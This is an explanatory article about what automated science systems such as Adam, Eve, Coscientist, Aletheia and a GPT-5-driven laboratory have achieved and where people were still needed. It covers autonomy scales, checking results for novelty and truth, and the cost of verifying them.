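# What Automated Science Systems Have Achieved and Where Humans Were Still Needed

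## The steps of research and how to tell who did them

Automated science systems are machines that do some or all of the work of research, such as proposing hypotheses, choosing and running experiments, interpreting results, and proving theorems. The earliest date from the 1950s, when the Logic Theorist program proved mathematical theorems. Current ones include programs that predict the shape of a protein, robot laboratories that run for weeks, and language models that write mathematical proofs. Researchers and companies have credited such systems with discoveries in chemistry, materials science, biology, machine learning, and mathematics, but other researchers have disputed some of these claims. The disputes are usually about which part of the work the machine did, and whether the result was correct, previously unknown, and valuable.

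### Seven steps

Researchers have no agreed way of dividing an investigation into parts. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, use four stages, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, uses five. Neither scheme gives a separate place to choosing the question or to judging whether the answer matters. A finer division, into seven research steps, does. A baker whose bread has gone wrong might take all seven:

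1. Choosing the question. The loaves have come out dense since November, and the baker decides to find out why.
2. Forming a hypothesis. The kitchen is colder in winter, so perhaps the yeast works too slowly.
3. Choosing the experiment. The baker will split one batch of dough and leave half on the counter and half in a warm cupboard.
4. Carrying it out. This is the weighing, kneading, waiting, baking and measuring.
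5. Interpreting the result. The loaf from the cupboard is a third taller, which fits the hypothesis, but the cupboard is also damper than the counter.
6. Checking that it is true and new. The baker repeats the test with the dampness held equal, gets the same result, then opens a baking manual and finds the effect described there.
7. Judging whether it matters. Science gains nothing. The bakery gains a reason to buy a heated cupboard.

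Machines took over some of the middle steps first. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) begins the history of machine discovery in the sciences with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra. These are the patterns an instrument records when it breaks molecules into fragments. DENDRAL combined chemists' written-down knowledge with a search through possible structures, and it performed like an expert in that narrow field. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues described in a 1987 book, searched tables of numbers for ratios and products that stayed constant, and so rediscovered known scientific laws. Both programs mostly worked on data that people had chosen and collected. By King's account, an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990.

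### Tools, agents, laboratories and scientists

A predictive tool makes one kind of prediction from one kind of input. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. People choose the inputs and decide what to do with the predictions.

An agent is an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions with tools such as code, databases or instruments. To investigate the dense bread, it might search the baking literature, analyse the shop's temperature log and write up a proposed test, all without anyone baking.

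In a self-driving laboratory, software selects experiments and robots run them within limits that people set. This is a closed loop, meaning that the results of one round determine the next without a person choosing. For example, a robot kitchen would make a loaf at one temperature, measure its height, and then try other temperatures until it found the one that made the tallest loaf. It could do this without any representation of why warmth helps.

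King's group built Adam, a robot that tested hypotheses about yeast genes. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that also handles explanations. For example, such a system would consider slow yeast and weak flour as competing explanations, bake loaves to distinguish between them, and revise the probability of each. King's table lists a 2024 program called The AI Scientist, which produces machine-learning papers, as an agentic system despite its name.

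King also grades systems by how much people intervene:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Calculates or searches on explicit request | Supply the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, provide inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme, select and approve repeatedly |
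| 3: closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Poses subsidiary questions, forms and tests hypotheses, reports conclusions in a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, runs long programmes | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

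The robot kitchen belongs at level 3. The level measures only human intervention, so the kitchen would stay there whether it found a better way of making bread than any baker had or had a broken thermometer and reached only false conclusions. King accepts that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. Reliability, significance and risk therefore need to be reported separately.

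A system's level also depends on the scale used. Google's Co-Scientist generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses. Wei and colleagues list it as an example of "full agentic discovery", the third of their four levels, and the fourth is a future prospect. *AutoResearch AI* puts it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because people still have to judge whether its output is valid and new. Wei and colleagues rate systems by how much of the research cycle they cover, while *AutoResearch AI* rates them by who has the authority to accept a result.

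Even within a single project, AI's share of the work can differ too much between steps to be summed up in one number. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model, the developers rated AI's part in their own work on a five-level scale. They rated running experiments at level 4 and designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2.

### Who was responsible for what

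Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, replace the single number with four questions: who sets the objective, who picks the next experiment or measurement, who carries it out and fixes problems when it fails, and who decides that the evidence supports the claim.

The Mars rover Perseverance shows how much the answers can differ. Mission scientists set the objective. One of the rover's instruments, PIXL, identifies interesting spots in a rock from their chemical composition and measures them for longer, under rules the mission supplied. Navigation software handled about 90 per cent of 32.1 km of driving. The mission's scientists decide what the measurements mean. The four questions do not cover who supplied the hypothesis, who checked that the result was new or who judged it important, so a reader has to ask those separately.

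A system that runs for a week without human help may depend on a year of human work beforehand. Before the robot kitchen starts, somebody has built the arm, written the protocol, decided to measure height and fixed the range of temperatures. These choices belong to the brief, the instruction in which people tell a system what to look for and what data, tools and limits to work with. A good brief can contain much of the discovery. If the baker stocks the kitchen with three flours and one of them turns out to be the answer, the search was short because the baker had already narrowed the choice to three. King notes that self-driving laboratories in general choose from actions and measurements that people defined in advance.

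Human work after the run also affects who gets credit. If a chemist must identify the product and discard the bad results, the machine and the chemist share credit for the reported success rate. For these reasons, Xu and colleagues count human work before, during and after a campaign, and warn that a figure for unattended hours can hide it. The count should also weight each contribution, since, as King points out, replacing a reagent bottle is different from supplying the decisive idea.

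### True, new and important

"The AI discovered X" contains three claims: X is true, nobody knew it before, and it matters. The mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős have made it unusually easy to see that some of these claims can be true when others are false. Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of the problems, each with a status such as "open" or "solved". At the end of October 2025 the list had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

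In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Le and Luong (2026) applied Google's AI agent, Aletheia, to 700 problems labeled "open". According to a news account, *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia returned purported solutions to 212, of which mathematicians could grade 200. They found 137 wrong. Of the remaining 63 solutions, 13 were correct under the intended reading of the problem and 50 were correct only under some other reading.

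The next step was the novelty check, which tested whether a correct result was already known. Feng and colleagues count eight of the 13 problems as already solved in the literature and five as having seemingly new solutions; the news account gives nine and four. In assessing importance, Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

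A result can also be useful without being new. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model found published solutions to ten problems not marked as solved on the list of Erdős problems. Finding them saves mathematicians some of the effort they had been wasting on problems with known answers.

A claim that something is new also needs to specify what it is new to. In a 2026 correction, the makers of A-Lab, a robot laboratory for materials, narrowed their claim to materials new to the platform that had predicted them. Most papers mix old and new ideas, so *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) argues for checking the novelty of each claim separately. One test added a known contribution to each of 100 proposals. The claim-by-claim checker correctly kept 91 of them, while the best of seven existing checks kept 76 and rejected the other 24, along with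 their new ideas.

### What it costs to find out

A result's verifier is whatever decides that the result is right. It can be a measurement, a proof checker, a score or a human expert. In the baker's case, it is a ruler. King holds that review by another language model is not enough, and that machine-generated claims must in the end be tested against nature or formally proved.

The work required for that test varies enormously. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker, a program that tests every step, can accept or reject it without a laboratory, and anyone in doubt can run the checker again. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the problem, because a system can answer the wrong question, as Aletheia did fifty times.

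A chemical reaction uses up reagents and instrument time, and its result can be ambiguous. If no product is detected, the reaction may not work, a pump may have failed to deliver, or the detector may have missed the product. Xu and colleagues require an independent physical check to tell these apart, such as weighing what the pump delivered. A promising result then needs new evidence, because the best of many noisy trials is partly due to luck and will probably be lower when repeated.

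That second look draws on the same budget as the search. In a simple model by Xu and colleagues, each search trial and each confirmation check costs one unit. Out of a budget of $N$ units, the laboratory reserves $K$ for checks. The remaining $N-K$ trials produce $C$ candidates, and the laboratory can check only $\min(C, K)$ of them. With 100 units, and one trial in four producing a candidate, the best plan reserves more than a fifth of the budget for checks. The conflict almost disappears if checks cost almost nothing.

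A clinical trial is among the hardest checks to run. It needs patients, it can take years, and ethics forbids giving people hundreds of poor candidates to see which one works. *AutoResearch AI* finds high autonomy more credible where computers can run and quickly verify the outputs, and less so where claims depend on physical experiments or delayed results. If checking is quick and easy, a system can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. When checking is slow or expensive, somebody has to pick a few outputs for further work before anyone knows which are right. This selection is called triage, and in many studies people do it.

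### Present or necessary

A person can be present while an automated system works without being necessary to the result. Suppose an apprentice watches a robot kitchen bake bread overnight. The apprentice is necessary if they save the batch by noticing that the thermostat has stuck, but not if they only watch. The two loaves would look the same, so the finished product can't show whether the apprentice was needed.

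Working out who did each step of a study starts with a provenance record, a log of who or what made each decision and on what evidence. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes an audit of the messages between people and AI agents running experiments together. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's input, and 59 to 68 per cent of corrections involved more than one participant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes how to turn such a record into a short report with human and AI contributions in separate columns. A provenance record can also reveal faults that inspecting the output would not, such as an AI running experiments before anyone had agreed on their design.

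A log of this kind shows who contributed what, but not whether each contribution was necessary. The direct test of necessity is to give the same system the same brief with and without the person. Without that test, it helps to know what the reviewers changed. If a scientist approved all of a hundred proposals, the log gives no reason to think the approval was needed. If the scientist rejected forty, and those forty failed when somebody ran them anyway, that is strong evidence that the review was needed. The Erdős study comes close to this second case, because most of the answers passed on would have been wrong without its human graders. The finding holds only for that system at that date, since a later model might sort the answers itself.

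Checking an idea does not make someone its source, even when the checking is necessary. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted work in information theory, treats a lemma (an intermediate result on the way to a theorem) that came from AI as an AI-assisted contribution, however carefully people verify it. Conversely, a largely machine-made argument may depend on one crucial human correction, which the label "AI-proved" would hide from anyone trying to build on the work.

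## Adam, the robot that tested hypotheses about yeast genes

Ross King's group, then at Aberystwyth University, built two robots to study yeast genes. The first, described in *Nature* in 2004, rediscovered known facts. The second, Adam, went into service at the end of 2005, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010). Adam's results appeared in *Science* in April 2009, and King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Later accounts often treat the two robots as one, although the evidence for each is different.

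### Orphan enzymes

A yeast cell makes most of the chemicals it needs from a few nutrients, through long chains of reactions. An enzyme, usually a protein, drives each reaction, and a gene carries the instructions for making it. Biologists call a yeast enzyme an orphan when they know it exists but don't know which of the roughly 6,000 yeast genes encodes it.

Researchers can find the gene by testing how yeast strains grow. Laboratories keep strains that each lack one gene. If the missing gene encoded an enzyme in the chain of reactions that makes tryptophan, which the cell needs to live, the strain will not grow on a basic medium. It will grow if someone adds a chemical that comes after the missing step in the chain. Researchers can therefore locate the missing step by seeing which chemicals restore growth.

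Both robots reasoned about these chains with a logical model, a program that lists which chemicals each reaction consumes and produces. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) gives the model's rule for predicting growth, which is that a strain grows if, and only if, an unbroken path of reactions leads from the medium to the products the cell needs. From "this strain cannot make tryptophan" the program could deduce "this strain will not grow". Abduction instead infers a possible cause from an effect. If the strain does not grow, perhaps it cannot make tryptophan. Abduction supplies hypotheses, but it can go wrong because the true cause may be missing from the model.

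### Choosing an experiment by probability and cost

Suppose yeast makes a vital product D from A in three steps, A → B → C → D, and a strain that lacks one gene does not grow. The gene might encode the enzyme for any of the three steps. Earlier evidence makes step 1 twice as likely as either of the others. The laboratory can add B to the medium for £12 or C for £10, and each possible result changes the probabilities:

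| The gene's enzyme carries out | At the start | Growth with B | No growth with B | Growth with C | No growth with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (A → B) | 50% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Step 2 (B → C) | 25% | 0% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Step 3 (C → D) | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Adding B first leaves only one hypothesis half the time. Otherwise the laboratory has to buy C as well, so the expected cost is 12 + 0.5 × 10 = £17. Adding C first leaves two hypotheses three times out of four, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.75 × 12 = £19. A laboratory that always ran the cheapest experiment first would start with C and expect to pay £2 more. If B cost £30, starting with C would be cheaper, at an expected £32.50 against £35 for starting with B.

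The 2004 robot applied the same reasoning to larger sets. If $H$ is the set of surviving hypotheses and $T$ the set of available experiments, the minimum expected cost of finding the answer is

$$EC(H,T)=\min_{t\in T}\big[C_t+p(t)\,EC(H_t,T-t)+(1-p(t))\,EC(H_{\bar t},T-t)\big]$$

Here $C_t$ is the price of experiment $t$, $p(t)$ is the probability of a positive result, and $H_t$ and $H_{\bar t}$ are the hypotheses that remain after a positive and a negative result, respectively.

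No computer can work this out exactly when there are many experiments, so the robot estimated each future cost as the average price of the remaining experiments times the number it would probably still need, $J_H=-\sum_{h} p(h)\lfloor\log_2 p(h)\rfloor$. The formula uses a logarithm because an ideal yes-or-no test halves the remaining possibilities, so isolating a hypothesis with a probability of one in eight takes three tests (Craven, 2009, *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, a university lecture).

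Real results are noisier than those in the table. King and colleagues put the noise in the first robot's growth readings at about 25 per cent, mostly from contamination. If one reading in four were wrong, growth with B would raise the probability of step 1 from 50 to only 75 per cent, and the laboratory would have to repeat the test.

### The 2004 test against chance, thrift and graduate students

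The first robot had to work out the roles of eight genes in the pathway that makes tryptophan and two related amino acids. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot could add nine chemicals singly or in pairs, which made 45 combinations for each gene and 360 experiments in all. The most expensive chemical cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. Running all the experiments would have taken over 180 days, but the robot had five rounds, or ten days.

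King and colleagues compared the probability-and-cost rule with choosing experiments at random and with always choosing the cheapest. The rule reached accurate answers faster and for less money than either alternative. In the group's earlier simulations, always choosing the cheapest experiment had spent less on chemicals but taken longer. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also attempted the task. Craven quotes the team's finding of "no significant difference" between the robot and the best human in the number of rounds needed. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, so it shows only that the robot performed close to the best of the nine.

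The task was also tightly limited. The team had fitted its reference model to both the known pathway and its own growth experiments, so the robot was searching for answers its builders already knew. For five of the eight genes, experiments with the nine chemicals could not narrow the answer to a single enzyme, and the team accepted a group of enzymes instead. A person still carried the plates of yeast in and out of the incubators.

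### How Adam looked for new genes

Finding something unknown took a much larger model. The first had about ten reactions, while Adam's covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. Generating hypotheses by logic alone was too slow at that size, so Adam borrowed from what biologists knew about other organisms. The team's *Supporting Online Material* for the *Science* article sets out the procedure:

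1. Find a reaction that has no known yeast gene and whose loss should disturb growth.
2. Look up the genes that encode the enzyme for that reaction in other organisms.
3. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
4. Propose that each of these encodes the orphan enzyme.

One such enzyme, 2A2OA, helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s without establishing which genes encode it. Adam's database contained only one gene for it, from the rat. Three yeast genes resembled the rat gene, which gave Adam three hypotheses.

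To test the hypotheses, Adam had to look for small effects, because biologists had already found most of the strains that fail to grow. It grew normal yeast and a strain lacking the gene in question, each with and without an added nutrient, using 24 wells of a 96-well plate for each of the four combinations. Software fitted a growth curve to the measurements from each well, then tested whether the nutrient changed the two strains' growth by different amounts, since a nutrient may help any yeast.

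Adam applied this fixed design to the new hypotheses instead of ranking experiments by probability and cost. It separately repeated the 2004 task with slightly better results than the first robot, which showed that it could run whole cycles of experiments by itself. Adam therefore made its new findings with a simpler method applied on a large scale, and the evidence that robots can choose experiments cleverly comes from a problem whose answers people already knew.

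### What became of the twenty hypotheses

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. After people had gone through the literature, the results fell out as follows:

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| No earlier evidence, and growth tests support it (p < 0.05) | 12 |
| Earlier publications already supported it | 6 |
| Probably wrong | 1 |
| No earlier evidence, and growth tests inconclusive | 1 |

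Team members then tested three candidate genes for 2A2OA by hand. They purified the protein each gene encodes, measured its activity directly, and found the activity Adam had predicted in all three. They also bred strains lacking two of the genes, and the results fitted the predictions. But a public database already listed this role for one of the three, ARO8, so it belongs among the six. Direct tests therefore support two of the twelve new findings, and the evidence for the other ten is differences in growth. In *Rusty C3PO* (2009), the University of Cambridge told the press that manual experiments had confirmed Adam's hypotheses as "both novel and correct", but those experiments covered only some of them.

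How far to trust the other ten depends partly on the hypothesis that was probably wrong. Adam proposed that a gene called BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The growth evidence was among the strongest in the study: all 11 nutrients that Adam tried had the predicted kind of effect. Biologists had good evidence, however, that BCY1 encodes part of a switch that controls other enzymes, and a broken switch could disturb growth in the same way. Adam's model contained no such switches, so Adam could not consider the explanation. More measurements would not have helped, because a low p-value establishes that the strains grow differently and leaves the reason open. (BCY1 may do both jobs, so even this error is uncertain.)

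The six hypotheses with earlier support were not new. Adam had classed their enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The team treats the six as a positive control, a set of cases with known answers that shows whether a method works. It is fair to use them as evidence of accuracy, but the growth evidence for one of them, MEU1, was too weak to count, so the test could also miss a correct answer.

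When people checked Adam's 20 hypotheses against the literature, they found that six were not new and one was probably wrong. Without that check, Adam's list of discoveries would have been about 50% longer and would have included the probable mistake.

### What people supplied

Once Adam was running, it needed no human judgement to propose a gene, plan the growth tests, run them and interpret the curves. People supplied the rest:

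- **The domain.** King's group chose yeast metabolism and decided to look for orphan enzymes.
- **The model.** Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, biologists at Cambridge, helped to build it. The team took most of the gene database from a public source and froze its copy in October 2006.
- **The strains and conditions.** Adam drew on a ready-made library of strains lacking single genes. Oliver and Pir designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth media.
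- **The robot.** Caliper Life Sciences manufactured it, at a planned cost of £450,000. Technicians restocked it and stayed nearby in case it failed.
- **The confirmation.** People did the enzyme tests and the literature search, and worked out why biologists had missed these genes.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, also stresses that people engineered Adam's model, assays, search space and hardware in advance. A sceptic could go further and argue that the discoveries were already implicit in the set-up. King's team responded to this objection in 2009 that the knowledge was modest but not trivial, since the 2A2OA result was relevant to a 50-year-old puzzle.

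People had missed the genes because their effects are hard to detect, which supports the team's case. Of the 20 genes, 14 have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome that can compensate for a missing one, so deleting a single gene often changes growth only slightly. Detecting such a small change takes many careful repeats, and Adam made over 6.6 million measurements. The brief contained the method and the possible kinds of answer, but nobody could have worked out the twelve results from it without doing the experiments.

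### Eve and the turn to efficient search

Adam's successor, Eve, looked for drugs against tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve tests part of a library of compounds, retests the promising ones, and learns to predict a compound's activity from its structure. It then picks the next batch by combining high predicted activity with high uncertainty, so that it follows up good leads while still exploring. Unlike Adam, which tested explanations of what a gene does, Eve only has to find what works best, as the robot kitchen does.

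The team physically ran three rounds of this loop, with 96 compounds in each, and estimated the savings by simulation on stored results from a complete screen of about 14,400 compounds. In one simulation, testing between a third and a half of the library was cheapest. The drug finding that the team featured came instead from ordinary screening, in which Eve tested about 1,600 approved drugs. TNP-470, a compound researchers had investigated against cancer, blocked an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version. People confirmed this with a direct enzyme test. Earlier studies had already found that TNP-470 acts against another malaria parasite, so the new finding was its target. As with Adam, people had defined the problem and engineered the assays, and they still started some of the programs by hand.

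King's group has since returned to yeast on a larger scale. *Genesis* (2024) describes a robot scientist under construction with a thousand computer-controlled miniature bioreactors. The group intends it to run a thousand hypothesis-led experimental cycles a day. Bjurström, Gower and colleagues again studied yeast genes of unknown function in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026). Gower, Naval and colleagues combined AI agents with formal scientific knowledge and laboratory tests in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026).

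Language models can now attempt Adam's kind of task without a hand-built model of the domain. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built an agent called Albert for ARIA, a British research funding agency, and placed it in five virtual worlds with about five invented laws each. Albert writes several hypotheses, picks one to test with simulated instruments, and repeats until it submits a theory. In results from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither it nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. These are the best results from three runs. The scoring did not penalise false laws, so a mistake like Adam's over BCY1 would not have lowered Albert's score.

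## Machines that choose and run chemical reactions

A chemical reaction rarely turns all of its starting material into the intended product. The share that becomes the product is called the yield, and it depends on the temperature, the solvent, the catalyst and the amount of each ingredient. Chemists spend much of their time looking for combinations that improve it. The task suits a machine because an instrument can measure the yield. Eve's search was similar but limited to a fixed library of compounds. A machine that looks for reaction conditions can mix its ingredients in any proportions, so it has far more options than it could try.

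### The mobile robot at Liverpool

In 2020 a group at the University of Liverpool reported a robot that moved freely around a laboratory and operated its equipment. Burger, Maffettone and Gusev's *A mobile robotic chemist* describes this as automating the researcher rather than the instruments. The robot looked for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It weighed out the solid catalyst, dispensed the liquids, shone light on the samples and measured the result. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, and Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* reports that it worked for 172 of the 192 hours. The best mixtures it found were six times as active as those it started with.

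The search had ten variables. If each had only three possible settings, there would be 59,049 mixtures, and 688 experiments would cover just over 1 per cent of them. The robot therefore used a method called Bayesian optimisation to choose which mixtures to try.

### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next trial

The method repeats three steps. A statistical model predicts the yield of every option and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a score, and the machine tries the option with the highest score. The model then uses the result to update its predictions.

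Suppose a chemist can run a reaction at 60, 70, 80 or 110 °C. Before the first trial, the model forecasts a yield of 50 per cent at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 points. It also assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields. The correlation $\rho$ between two yields is 0.8 if the temperatures are 10 °C apart and 0.6 if they are 20 °C apart, and it goes on falling at that rate until it reaches zero at 50 °C. The first trial, at 60 °C, gives a yield of 70 per cent. If that measurement is exact, the forecast $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for any other temperature become

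$$\mu = 50+\rho\,(70-50), \qquad \sigma = 20\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The good result at 60 °C raises the forecast for 70 °C to 66 per cent and narrows its uncertainty to 12 points. It has no effect on the forecast for 110 °C, which is too far away.

One common scoring rule, the upper confidence bound, is

$$a(x)=\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets how much the machine values uncertainty. With $\kappa=2$, the scores are:

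| Temperature | Forecast after one trial | Score | Forecast after two trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 70 (measured) | 70 | 70 (measured) | 70 |
| 70 °C | 66 ± 12 | 90 | 74 ± 8.9 | 92 |
| 80 °C | 62 ± 16 | **94** | 78 (measured) | 78 |
| 110 °C | 50 ± 20 | 90 | 60 ± 17.3 | **95** |

The machine tries 80 °C next. The model predicts a slightly lower yield there than at 70 °C, but the prediction is less certain, so the yield might be much higher. The measured yield is 78 per cent. The model combines the two measurements, and the machine runs the third trial at 110 °C. With $\kappa=0$, the machine would have kept choosing 60 °C and never found the better yield at 80 °C. If $\kappa$ were very large, it would keep trying untested temperatures and make little use of earlier results.

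The Liverpool robot used a search method that picks several mixtures at a time. Its model contained only ingredient amounts and activity measurements, with no chemistry to connect them, so the robot could find that an ingredient helped and use more of it, but could not determine why it helped.

The group chose the problem, the ten variables and the starting mixtures, and Benjamin Burger built and programmed the robot. He told Lab Online that the biggest challenge was making it robust, because a machine that makes thousands of delicate movements must very rarely fail at any of them. The choice of starting mixtures also affects the headline improvement, which would have looked larger from a worse starting point.

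### Coscientist reads the manual

Bayesian optimisation starts with no knowledge of chemistry, and somebody has to program the instruments for it. A language model might help with both problems. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. Their system, Coscientist, is built around OpenAI's GPT-4 and is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist. They gave GPT-4 four commands, which let it search the web, run Python code, search technical documentation and run an experiment.

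The documentation search mattered because some of the equipment was newer than GPT-4's training data. A separate model converted each section of the robot's manual into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When GPT-4 submitted a query, the search converted it the same way and returned the sections whose numbers were closest to the query's.

For the main test, the team asked Coscientist to carry out two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-based molecules. A plate held the starting materials for both reactions, and two catalysts and two bases to choose from. Coscientist looked up the reactions on the web (about half the time on Wikipedia), chose suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program failed because it used the wrong name for a heating-module command.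 Coscientist consulted the manual, corrected the name and ran the program again. Chemical analysis then found the expected product of each reaction.

*Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, reports that the system "nailed it on the first try", but omits the failed program. The system's correction of that program is more interesting, since a fixed script would have stopped at the failure.

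Boiko and colleagues report that people moved the plates by hand during this test but made no decisions. Coscientist needed more help with a simpler task, identifying which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid. It succeeded only after a prompt to think about how colours absorb light. When it ran an analysis at a commercial remote-controlled laboratory, the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample, and the team concluded that such laboratories need automatic quality checks.

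The couplings showed that Coscientist could carry out known chemistry. To see whether it could also improve a reaction, the team used two published datasets in which chemists had already measured the yield of every combination of conditions. GPT-4 had 20 turns, enough to try 5 to 7 per cent of the combinations, and looked up the yield after each. The team scored each trial by its normalised advantage:

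$$\frac{\text{yield}-\text{average yield}}{\text{best yield}-\text{average yield}}$$

If the average yield were 40 per cent and the best 90, a trial that yielded 65 would score 0.5. GPT-4's best result so far was better than that of standard Bayesian optimisation on the dataset where the team compared the two.

There are two reasons for caution. GPT-4 may have seen the public datasets in training, although Boiko and colleagues argue that its first guesses would then have been better. The trials chosen by Bayesian optimisation also stayed close to average throughout, which may only mean that its settings favoured exploration, as a large $\kappa$ does. The University of Liverpool group's follow-up with more controls, *Can We Automate Scientific Reasoning in Closed Loop Experiments*, reports that language models alone beat both Bayesian optimisation and hybrids of the two in some cases, so neither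 method is always better.

### GPT-5 and a cheaper way to make protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria and keep the lysate, the liquid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, plus salts, amino acids and an energy source. The method is fast but expensive, and its many ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

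In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, announced that GPT-5 had found a cheaper recipe for making proteins without living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes six rounds of experiments on more than 36,000 mixtures. The preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gives the cost as $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe.

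People chose the problem. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty says the two companies discussed several ideas before settling on this one. They also decided that GPT-5 would vary the mixture and aim for the lowest cost per gram. The test protein was sfGFP, an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount of protein by its brightness. The baseline came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, which had tested 1,231 mixtures.

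GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, which held 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. Robots filled the wells, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed more plates. Between and during the rounds, people changed what it had to work with:

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What people changed |
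|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated some ingredients to reduce measurement noise |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Supplied the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Supplied web access, analysis tools, more data and the Jewett laboratory's paper; improved the DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept much the same set-up |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

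The preprint's total for the six rounds is 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures, although its figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. The larger totals of 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures cover everything the team ran in six months.

In round 0, GPT-5 noted that results from identical wells on the same plate varied by more than 40 per cent. Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand, diluted some so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation then fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5 could not have found or fixed the cause from the data it received.

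Performance jumped in round 3, and many mixtures beat the earlier recipe's results in plates for the first time. But people had changed so much at once that nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's reasoning, the published recipe or the better materials. Buntz reports that Jewett has called the new recipe "broadly similar" to the Stanford one. But before seeing the Stanford paper, GPT-5 had already suggested replacing certain expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper forms, which was central to the Stanford savings. It had not listed nicotinamide, another Stanford ingredient, among its priorities at that point, yet all six top recipes contain it.

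### Where the $276 went

The saving of $276 per gram also depended on amounts that GPT-5 did not choose. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the Stanford recipe. Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both, with lysate at 25 per cent of the volume instead of 30 and DNA at 5 nanomolar instead of 8.7. Based on the preprint's figures, lysate and DNA cost about $1,530 per litre of reaction in the Stanford recipe and $1,200 in the new one. At the Stanford yield and reagent prices, that change alone would have cut the cost to about $560 per gram. It therefore accounts for two-fifths to half of the saving, depending on whether it is counted after or before the other changes.

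Most of the rest came from a higher yield (3.04 grams of protein per litre, compared with 2.39), and a smaller part came from cheaper reagents. GPT-5's mixtures also deserve some credit for the lysate and DNA savings, because cutting those ingredients could easily have lowered the yield.

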